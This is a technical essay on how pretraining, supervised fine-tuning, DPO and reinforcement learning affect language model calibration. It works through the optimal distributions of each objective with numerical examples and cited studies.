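Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. We would expect this from the theory, because a weak model can be calibrated if it is suitably unsure. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

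Comparing released models from different families doesn't show which stage of training caused the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one with supervised fine-tuning on instructions and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the training objectives, since log loss is a proper score for the next token and the DPO objective is not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and the data changed between stages along with the objective.

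The DPO model is miscalibrated when measured against these four answer keys. But the keys record which answers are correct, whereas DPO trained the model on which responses someone preferred. A model could have the right probabilities for some reweighting of text towards preferred responses and still fail all four tests. An answer key can't rule this out, because that would require specifying the reweighted distribution and measuring the model's log loss on it.

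### Base models that reason before answering

Base models lost their calibration when they used chain of thought on mathematics. They became underconfident, whereas miscalibrated post-trained models are usually overconfident. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times, gets the right answer 30 times, and gives various wrong answers the other 20 times. Its most common answer is right, but its confidence in that answer is only 60%. If this happens on every problem, the model's accuracy is 100% and its calibration error is 40 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often led by only a small margin.

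They had expected chain of thought to cause miscalibration, because a model that needs to work through a problem usually cannot predict its answer at the first token. To test this, they trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, right after the question, how often the model would give each answer. The add-on learned from the model's own sampled answers, so it did not need to know which were correct. They tested each model on GSM8K with three response styles, which gave 15 combinations. The model tended to be well calibrated when the add-on could learn to predict its answers. The badly calibrated combinations were those that used chain of thought and the one in which the smallest model answered in sentences. Fifteen combinations from one model family and one dataset are limited evidence, but the results could easily have contradicted the expectation.

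Miscalibration against an answer key therefore does not show that a model is a policy in the strong sense. These base models had learned only to predict text. If miscalibration against the key made a model a policy, the same weights would count as a predictor when prompted for one word and as a policy when prompted to show their working.

The base model could fail this test and still be predicting text when it reasons. A student's solution can go wrong at any line, so a good forecast of student solutions should spread its probability over many mistakes. Such a forecast would look underconfident on this test if the most common solution were nearly always right. Small errors in predicting each line can also add up over a long solution. The diagram can't distinguish between these explanations because it only compares final answers with a key.

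The post-trained models that used chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Even the direction of the error thus depends on the reference distribution, so a model does not have a single miscalibration.

### Reinforcement learning in the studies of 2026

Several papers from 2026 measured calibration before and after reinforcement learning that graded responses with automatic checks. Most used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average grades more likely.

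In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24, a set from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end it was nearly certain of almost all its answers. Ordinary calibration error can fall during such training just because the model gets more answers right, so Ma and colleagues also measured the error in only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

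Ma and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which Nakkiran and colleagues list as a post-trained model, separately from the pretrained Qwen3-8B-Base. Qwen3-8B was already heavily overconfident on mathematics before Ma and colleagues trained it. Their result is about what more reinforcement learning adds, so it cannot show what post-training as a whole does to a calibrated base model.

It is also unclear what the confidence of 0.88 measures. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 500-token solution to reach 0.88, the tokens would need a typical probability of about 0.9997, which is hard to believe. The figure seems more likely to be a length-corrected probability or a confidence that the model states in words. A rise to 0.98 would mean something different for each of these measures, and only some of them give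 the probability that the answer is right.

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the objective. Without a bonus for variety, a model with the highest possible average grade gives wrong answers no probability, so the objective does push models towards certainty. Ma and colleagues go too far when they argue that any such model puts all its probability on a single correct response, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the same grade.

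Measured against the AIME24 answer key, the model was already overconfident, and further training made it more so. Sharpening the starting model's distribution would also raise its confidence and shrink its variance. The sharpened version is a fair candidate for Q because the starting model was fixed before this round of training began. Ma and colleagues did not test this because they were looking for a way to repair calibration.

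Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised training on the same 500 questions, using the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. The results below are for their smallest and largest models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | as released | 67.5 | 29.9 |
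| Qwen3-1.7B | supervised | 68.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 73.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | as released | 80.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | supervised | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 83.8 | 14.8 |

GRPO slightly lowered the calibration error here, which Yaldiz and colleagues put down mostly to better accuracy. A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B was still close to that extreme, with wrong answers on 16.2% of the questions and a calibration error of 14.8 points. On OpenBookQA, a science test that neither kind of training used, the GRPO version of Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time, which left little room for overconfidence. Its calibration error there was only 4.9 points, nearly as low as the supervised version's 4.3.

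Supervised training did well for the reason the theorem suggests. It minimized log loss on the letter in the answer key, so the key was both the training target and the test's reference distribution. But the supervised models answered at once, while the GRPO models reasoned first, and the swapped-reasoning experiment showed that reasoning alone can push the last token's probability to nearly 1. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from measuring the last token's probability, and counting sampled answers instead might have narrowed it.

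Sahoo tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by training it with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was +1 for agreeing and −1 for contradicting, with a bonus for confident wording. Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, calibration error in the answer letters went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). Training was short and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts.

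A null result on the exam key does not show that the model is still a predictor. Sahoo's calibration test contained only plain exam questions, and training might have changed how the model treats a user's mistaken suggestion without changing its answers to those questions. The control was again the post-trained release, although Sahoo describes its weights as raw pretrained ones.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, which Nakkiran and colleagues class as pretrained only. For each question, they measured how often a right response had a higher length-corrected probability than a wrong one, which differs from calibration in the sense used so far. A score of 100% is a perfect ranking and 50% is chance. During GRPO training, the models' accuracy rose while this ranking got steadily worse.

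The choice of metric matters here because a model can rank its answers well and still be miscalibrated, or the reverse. If a calibrated model halves all its confidences, it keeps its ranking but is no longer calibrated. The earlier forecaster who gave every answer 0.7 was calibrated but could not rank the answers at all. Wang and colleagues say that their confidence score is not comparable to a probability of being right, so they avoid the usual calibration error. They attribute the decline to GRPO's updates, which push right responses up and wrong ones down with the same force however far apart they already are. Training can therefore concentrate on easy questions whose answers are already in the right order, and the probabilities of right and wrong responses both rise.

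A model can predict text well even if its probabilities are very poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Ordinary writing contains many fluent, popular mistakes, and a perfect predictor of schoolchildren's homework would give some of them a higher probability than the correct solution. A worse ranking shows that the model's probabilities have become less useful for picking out right answers.

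Reinforcement learning can also produce good calibration if the reward favors it. Ma and colleagues tested a method called RLCR, which adds a Brier score to the reward so that a model gets the most reward by reporting its true chance of being right. RLCR cut calibration error substantially compared with plain GRPO but lost some accuracy. Ma and colleagues' own method has the model state its confidence after its answer and rewards the two separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it lowered calibration error from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as plain GRPO.

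Training selected these models' stated confidence for the reward it earned, just as it selected their answers. The stated confidence is therefore the output of a policy in the strong sense, but it is also a reasonable forecast of the answer key. The labels "policy" and "predictor" are thus not mutually exclusive.

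## Which distribution each training objective makes optimal

The studies described so far measured finished models against an answer key. Whether such a model could still be predicting another distribution depends partly on which probabilities perfect training on its objective would produce. An objective with a single best distribution that someone could write down before training provides a natural candidate for Q. If many distributions are equally good, the objective doesn't provide a candidate, and the claim that the model predicts no distribution is harder to rule out.

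The earlier question with three answers is enough to compare the objectives. The base model gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. Here p₀ denotes these probabilities, and p denotes the probabilities after further training. Each complete answer counts as one outcome, however many tokens it contains.

### Log loss

For training on a fixed set of texts, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the expected log loss into two parts:

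expected log loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ p)

D is the distribution of the training texts, and H(D) is its entropy, the loss of a perfect forecast. Training can't change H(D), so the only optimum is p = D. If demonstrators answer A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%, the optimum is 80/15/5, whatever the base model's probabilities were. Developers fix this distribution when they choose the data, so supervised fine-tuning has an admissible Q.

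The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(D ‖ p) is an average over texts drawn from D, and it becomes very large if p gives almost no probability to a text that D contains. A model too simple to match D therefore minimises it by covering everything in D, even if the model also produces some texts that D lacks. KL(p ‖ D) is an average over the model's own outputs, so it heavily penalises texts that D lacks and barely penalises omissions. Both are zero when p equals D, so the order matters only when p differs from D.

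### Expected reward alone

Reinforcement learning without a penalty maximises the average reward, Σ p(y) r(y), where p(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y and r(y) is the reward for it. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best p puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. If the grader gives 1 for B and 0 for the others, the optimum is 0/100/0. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

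A model's collapse onto the best answer does not show that it predicts no distribution. "The answer that the grader scores highest" is a short rule that defines a distribution for every prompt without referring to the model. That distribution puts all its probability on one answer, and a model that always gives that answer has a log loss of zero on it.

Ties are a bigger problem for the prediction view. If the grader accepts both A and B, every split between them earns an average reward of 1, including 60/40/0, 100/0/0 and 1/99/0. The objective fixes the total probability of acceptable answers but not how it is divided among them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this is typical when an automatic checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

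### What settles the split between equally good answers

If the objective leaves the split open, the training process has to settle it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how in a simplified case. Their model applies softmax to a table with one score per answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. For two answers i and j,

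d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where t is training time and a is an answer's *advantage*, its reward minus the current average reward. If A and B earn the same reward, their advantages are equal, but A's is multiplied by a larger probability. A therefore pulls ahead of B even though the grader scores them the same.

In the example, the odds of A over B start at 2 to 1. Solving the equations gives odds of about 4 to 1 when C has fallen from 10% to 1%, 10 to 1 when C is at 0.1%, and 30 to 1 at 0.01%. Sinha and colleagues argue that such ratios grow exponentially. This overstates the speed for tied answers, because the advantage of A and B equals the probability of a wrong answer and so shrinks towards zero as training succeeds. The odds keep growing, but more and more slowly.

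Sinha and colleagues also trained models on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for variety. When they divided each reward by how often the model reached that outcome, the model covered all four. The division changes the target to a distribution proportional to reward, which in the example would be 50/50/0.

Huang, Yan and colleagues study a different idealised update, which raises reward but penalises moving away from the current model. It multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so their odds stay at 2 to 1. Real updates, though, use small random samples, and the noise accumulates. Suppose a noisy update takes a model from a 50/50 split to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average is still 50/50, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that, under a condition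 on the shape of the entropy curve, such noise lowers entropy on average even when every response earns the same reward.

These two mechanisms have different consequences for the no-distribution claim. If the more common answer always gains probability, the model ends up giving whichever acceptable answer was most probable under the base model. That rule is short and defines an admissible Q. If the outcome depends on noise, the final split is determined by which samples happened to be drawn, and it can't be described without reference to the training run. The no-distribution claim is most plausible in this second case, though only for the split among tied answers.

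### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

RLHF has usually subtracted a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. The objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p ‖ p₀).

To find its optimum, write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β), which puts both terms under one logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a distribution because it need not add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and define

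p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*).

Z does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. The only optimum is therefore p*, which is the base model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results renormalized.

If the grader gives B a score of 1 and the others 0, setting β to 1 multiplies B's 0.3 by e (about 2.72), which gives 0.815. The total is then 0.6 + 0.815 + 0.1 = 1.515, and dividing each value by that total gives about 40/54/7. The table shows the optimum for other values of β.

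| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 39.6% | 53.8% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.009% | 99.99% | 0.0015% |

A and C earn the same reward, so the penalty keeps the odds between them at the base model's 6 to 1 in every row. Likewise, if the grader accepts both A and B, the optimum approaches 67/33/0 as β shrinks, and A remains twice as likely as B. Dymetman calls this limit the *filtered model* because it is the base model with every failing answer removed.

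Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and p* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of B over A are 1 to 2. At a β of 1, the evidence multiplies these odds by 2.72, giving posterior odds of 1.36 to 1. At a β of 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence ten times. The "evidence" is an assumption that the text is good by the grader's standard. The posterior therefore describes what the base model would write if it had to meet that standard, and that text need not be true.

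One can sample exactly from p* without any training by drawing answers from the base model, keeping every B, and keeping each A or C with probability exp(−1/β). That probability is 37% when β is 1 and about 1 in 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of fine-tuning. They argue that reward without the penalty leads to collapse, and that some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. This is a reasonable argument about how to design training, but it doesn't settle what to call the result. Maximising the penalised reward is the same calculation as minimising KL(p ‖ p*), so the equivalence can't establish that the trained model is a "predictor" rather than a "policy".

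The optimum changes when a network can't predict which answer the grader will accept. Suppose the network can't distinguish between many questions, A is right on 70% of them and B on the rest, and the base model gives 70/30. The network has to give the same probabilities for all of them, so the relevant reward is each answer's average, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The optimum then gives A 78% at a β of 1 and 99.2% at a β of 0.1. A model that reached the optimum exactly would therefore be overconfident, because A is right only 70% of the time.

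### Small penalties and unfinished training

One objection in the forum debate is that this derivation, though correct, doesn't describe real models. Developers have used penalties with a weight as small as 0.001, which amounts to updating on the same evidence a thousand times, and have sometimes used no penalty at all. They also stop training long before the optimum, so the result depends on the path of training. The resulting models are often almost deterministic, unlike a base model conditioned on any natural criterion.

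When β is small, the optimum is still in the family of tilts, and the formula may predict that it is nearly deterministic. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward differences enter the formula through an exponential. At a β of 0.001, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by about 22,000. Reward model scores rarely tie, so a small β can make one response dominate. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the objective.

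*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the base model does, and infers that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the inference is too strong. In the last row of the table, A still has some probability but would appear about once in 11,000 samples.

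Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result for *strategies*, groups of solutions that training updates make more or less likely together. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. For two strategies that start out equally likely, a lead of 4.6β is enough for 99%. In their experiments, accuracy dropped abruptly late in training under five training recipes, two of which included divergence penalties. The tilt should raise average reward, at least on the training questions, so the drop suggests that these runs had moved away from it.

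Tied answers test the objection more fairly than near-determinism does. If the grader accepts A and B equally and the base model favors A by 2 to 1, the tilt keeps those odds for every β, so a trained model that gives 99 to 1 is not at the tilt. But if the base model already gave 99 to 1, the tilt would too. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering the penalty does not help a rare correct solution catch up with a common one. To support the objection, one would need to compare the odds before and after training, not just observe that the trained model repeats itself.

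Stopping training before convergence can also support using the tilt as an approximation. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, acknowledge that developers often omit the penalty and rarely train to convergence. They reason that the model therefore stays close to where it started, so the penalised objective is a reasonable approximation. But a model can be close to the base model without being on the tilt. In the simplified table of scores, if training without a penalty rewards only B and stops when B reaches 54%, the model gives A, B and C about 37%, 54% and 9%, whereas the tilt gives them about 40%, 54% and 7%. The odds of A over C have fallen from 6 to 1 to about 4 to 1, although neither earned any reward. The approximation still works well here, because this model loses only about 0.004 nats as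 a forecast of the tilt.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions. GRPO kept probability on both regions whenever the penalty was above zero, as the formula predicts. A language model shares its weights across prompts and tokens, so it can fail to reach the target distribution in many more ways.

### When the network cannot represent the target

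Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be unable to produce a tilted distribution with any setting of its weights. Dymetman argues that a small penalty can then cause collapse, even though the ideal target is diverse.

To illustrate this, he uses a toy language with three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and texts three tokens long, which makes 27 possible texts. The checker accepts a text if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the texts. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The model under training chooses its last token using only the middle one, so it can't copy the first token and can't reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine acceptable texts.

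At a β of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by repeating the previous token. At a β of 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six acceptable texts with a different token in the middle, but training left almost no probability on these.

Dymetman also found the weights that minimise KL(filtered ‖ p), as log-loss training on filtered text would. The resulting model kept much more variety but passed the check only about 39% of the time. The network was equally restricted in both cases. This divergence penalises omissions, so the best available model covers all nine texts and makes many mistakes. The penalised reward uses the divergence with the model as the first argument, so at a small β it favours a model that repeats one safe text.

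This is an exact calculation on a tiny example, and Dymetman describes the extension to large networks as a qualitative prediction. A modern language model can use every earlier token, so it doesn't have this limitation. But Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and simple checkers, no standard model that generates one token at a time can match the filtered distribution. Even a version of the toy model that could represent the filtered distribution collapsed at small β when gradient training started from the base model.

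The filtered model is an admissible Q if we don't count the checker against it. But at very small β, the trained toy model's extra log loss on filtered text was about 6.3 nats, compared with about 1.0 for the best model of the same restricted kind. An objective can therefore have an admissible optimum even if the model it produces predicts text from that optimum very poorly.

### Any model is optimal for some reward

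It is tempting to argue that a post-trained model must predict a tilted distribution because some reward makes its probabilities optimal. But such a reward exists for every model. Take any p that gives some probability to every answer, as the base model does, and define

r(y) = β log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

Then exp(r(y)/β) is p(y)/p₀(y), and multiplying this by p₀(y) gives p(y). The values p(y) add up to 1, so Z is 1 and p* equals p. The argument is therefore as uninformative as the observation that every model predicts its own output.

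When β is 1, the earlier fifth-power model is optimal for rewards of 0.48 for A, −2.29 for B and −6.69 for C, though no grader assigned these scores. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same construction, starting from a desired mixture of two bell curves and working out the reward that turns the base distribution into that mixture.

DPO turns this identity into a training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula for the tilted optimum to get the reward:

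r(y) = β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. The predicted probability that the rater prefers y₁ to y₂ then depends only on the difference

β log(p(y₁) / p₀(y₁)) − β log(p(y₂) / p₀(y₂)).

DPO adjusts the language model so that these differences predict the raters' recorded choices. Rafailov and colleagues call the resulting scores an implicit reward. The original reward can be recovered only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding the same number to every response's reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal distribution.

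Testing an implicit reward on new choices makes it informative. With β = 1, the fifth-power model's implicit reward predicts that raters will prefer A to B about 94% of the time, or with odds of 16 to 1. With β = 0.1, it predicts only about 57%. New raters' choices could show either prediction to be wrong, but only if the analyst fixes β before seeing them. Otherwise, the analyst could pick whichever value fit.

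DPO may not stop at a moderate tilt of the reference distribution, whatever the value of β. If A beat B in every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap widens, so no finite gap is optimal. The probability of B can then fall towards zero relative to A's.

A language model's good fit to a tilt is evidence of prediction only if developers fixed the reward (a checker or a reward model) before training the language model.

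### Rewarding a stated probability

The reward can itself be a proper score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, the method that Ma and colleagues later compared with plain GRPO. The model reasons, gives an answer and then states its confidence q as a number. Its reward is

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

This is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the chosen answer has a chance s of being right, the expected reward is

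s − s(q − 1)² − (1 − s)q² = s² − (q − s)².

The second term is zero only when q equals s, so the best stated confidence is the true chance of being right. The reward is then s², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, answering A with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for answering A with a confidence of 1 and 0.09 for answering B with a confidence of 0.3.

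Log loss is also a proper score, but Damani and colleagues show that using it in this role can reward wrong answers because it has no upper limit. Suppose the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model honestly states 50% confidence. If the reward is one point for a right answer minus log loss, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, so it scores higher. The same happens whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier version avoids this problem because its expected reward under honest confidence, s², is never below zero.

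The optimum for RLCR can be deterministic. In the 70/30 case, a model that always writes A and then "0.7" earns the highest possible reward. The token probabilities of A and "0.7" are both 100%, so a researcher who used the token probability of A as the model's confidence would find it overconfident by 30 points, even though the 0.7 it writes is a calibrated forecast.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B Base with GRPO and no KL penalty on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information needed to answer. The table shows the model's accuracy and the calibration error of its stated confidence. The last column is an average over six other datasets.

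| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if its stated confidence were always 100%. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on questions like those in training, which came from HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, the error was still large, at 0.21.

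Damani and colleagues also measured token probabilities, but only in the model trained for correctness alone. They averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens and found a calibration error of 0.36, about as bad as that of the stated confidence. Like Yaldiz and colleagues, they attribute the inflated token probabilities to the model settling on an answer while it reasons. These probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR's stated confidence.

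## Fitting a shifted distribution and checking it on new questions

The optimum of a training objective is a candidate for Q, but real training may not reach it. A researcher can test the candidate by fitting it to a model's answers on some prompts and checking it on others. One question was enough to identify the fifth-power model only because its numbers were exact. Identifying Q for a real model takes many more questions and a fair way to compare several candidates.

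### Five candidates

The table lists candidates from least to most flexible. A temperature or a power can only exaggerate or flatten the base model's existing preferences. A checker can remove any set of responses, a reward can multiply each response's probability by a different factor, and a corpus of demonstrations can have any frequencies.

| Candidate for Q | Number to fit | Pattern that counts against it |
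|---|---|---|
| Base model at one temperature | the temperature | the two models rank next tokens differently |
| One power of the base model's whole responses | the power, α | the two models rank whole responses differently |
| Base model filtered by a checker | none | the odds between two accepted responses change |
| Base model tilted by a known reward | β | the odds between two equally rewarded responses change |
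| Demonstration corpus | none | another model predicts new demonstrations better |

Any real network will show these patterns to some degree, so the researcher has to measure how large the mismatch is. For the power and the tilt, the fitting is fairly easy. Write M for the trained model's probabilities and p₀ for the base model's. For two responses to the same prompt, both candidates are special cases of

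ln[M(y₁) / M(y₂)] = α ln[p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β.

A pure power has no reward term, and a pure tilt has α = 1. The total used for rescaling cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, so the researcher needs only each response's reward and its log probability under each model. The researcher can then fit α or β by drawing a straight line through many pairs.

### The worked example on a second question

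On the first question, the base model gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 96.96%, 3.03% and 0.012%. Raising the base model's probabilities to the power of 5 and renormalizing produces the trained model's numbers. On a second question, the base model gives 50%, 40% and 10%. With the power fixed at 5, the candidate predicts 75.3%, 24.7% and 0.02%. The candidate could easily fail this test, but it passes if the trained model gives 74%, 26% and 0.03%, because the trained model's extra log loss on outcomes drawn from the candidate is then under 0.001 nats.

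If the trained model instead gives 10%, 89% and 1%, its extra loss is 1.20 nats, more than twice the 0.54 nats of an equal split. Changing the power would not fix this, because every positive power keeps A ahead of B. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which builds on a 2025 paper with the same main title, defines sharpening more broadly, as reweighting by any monotone function of the base probability that widens the gap between likely and unlikely sequences. These functions also preserve the order, so none of them can produce this reversal.

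The reversal does not rule out a tilt, because B may have earned a higher reward on the second question. Suppose the reward model scored A 1.39 points above B and 3.58 points above C on the first question. Training multiplied the odds of A over B by 16 and the odds of A over C by 1,296, and a β of 0.5 accounts for both. With the same β, the 10/89/1 split on the second question requires B to score about 1.20 points above A, and A about 0.35 above C. The researcher can look up these scores, and if the reward model put A above B on the second question, this tilt fails too.

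### Charging for free parameters

Testing on new prompts automatically penalizes most free parameters. A separate power for each prompt would fit the first set closely but predict nothing about the second. The new prompts should differ in subject and format from the old ones, since a random split of one exam only tests whether the candidate holds for that exam.

This penalty doesn't account for the researcher's choices. A researcher who tries twenty candidate distributions and reports the one that does best on the new prompts has used those prompts for fitting, so that distribution has to be tested on a third set of prompts.

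Statisticians also use explicit penalties for fitted parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, adds a penalty of half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each one. With 1,000 independent observations, that is about 3.5 nats, so a researcher who adds a reward term to a power should want the total log loss to fall by more than that.

### Repairing calibration with one temperature

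Some early evidence supports the simplest candidate. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) plotted the calibration of their model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor on three evaluations, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on all three. This is the result we would expect if RLHF had only sharpened each token's probabilities by a power of 2.5, because a temperature of 2.5 undoes that sharpening.

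However, the plots compare the model's probabilities with its accuracy, not with the base model's probabilities. Two forecasters can both be right on 60% of the questions where they are 60% sure and still favour different answers. The repaired model could therefore be well calibrated yet disagree with the base model on many questions. A test of the temperature candidate would compare the two models' probabilities question by question. Kadavath and colleagues mention a more direct comparison from earlier work, in which RLHF models and a base model at a lower temperature scored about the same on a test of gender bias. They called their own result a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not repair.

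In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, and trained an add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token instead of using a single one throughout. They report improvements in calibration of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. As a candidate for Q, this method has far more free parameters than a single temperature, because they include all the add-on's weights. Like a single temperature, it cannot change which token is the most probable.

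Temperature does not correct the confidence a model expresses in words either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still preferred phrases of certainty to phrases of doubt at the maximum temperature. Raising the temperature weakens a preference between two tokens but never reverses it, so this result counts against the temperature candidate for Q only if the base model preferred doubt. A reward tilt could explain the preference for certainty. An open reward model tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* scored phrases of certainty at 0.82 and phrases of doubt at −1.86. At a β of 1, that difference would multiply the odds in favour of certainty by more than 14.

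### Powers of whole responses

Raising the probability of a whole response to a power is different from lowering the temperature. Karan and Du prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) and give an example with two-letter texts. In a slightly altered version, a model writes "ab" 40% of the time, "ba" 30% and "bb" 30%, so the first letter is "a" 40% of the time and "b" 60%. A temperature of 0.25 raises these first-letter probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1, so the text starts with "a" only 16% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of the whole texts produces "ab" 61% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely single text. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes temperature as a local change at each token and the power as a global reweighting of whole responses.

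The difference also limits the argument from reversed order to single strings. Suppose that on the second question the base model spreads A's 50% evenly over five phrasings, while B and C have one phrasing each. Raising each string's probability to the fifth power and renormalizing then gives B 99.4%, though A is the more common answer in the base model. A researcher who groups responses by meaning before fitting could see this reversal and wrongly reject a power.

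Adding up the powered probabilities of all possible responses is infeasible, so Karan and Du sample from the power distribution approximately. Their program takes a response, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with odds that depend on the base model's probabilities for both and on how likely each was to be rewritten as the other. With enough repetitions, the responses follow the power distribution. The program builds each response in up to 16 blocks, with ten rewriting attempts per block, and on mathematics problems it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

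They compared the fourth power with models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA).

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model at low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Fourth power of the base model | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
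| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, sampling from the base model's power distribution achieves 87% of GRPO's gain over the base model, and low temperature alone achieves 67%. These results show that the base model could already produce many of the solutions, but two models can answer the same share of questions correctly while assigning very different probabilities to the answers.

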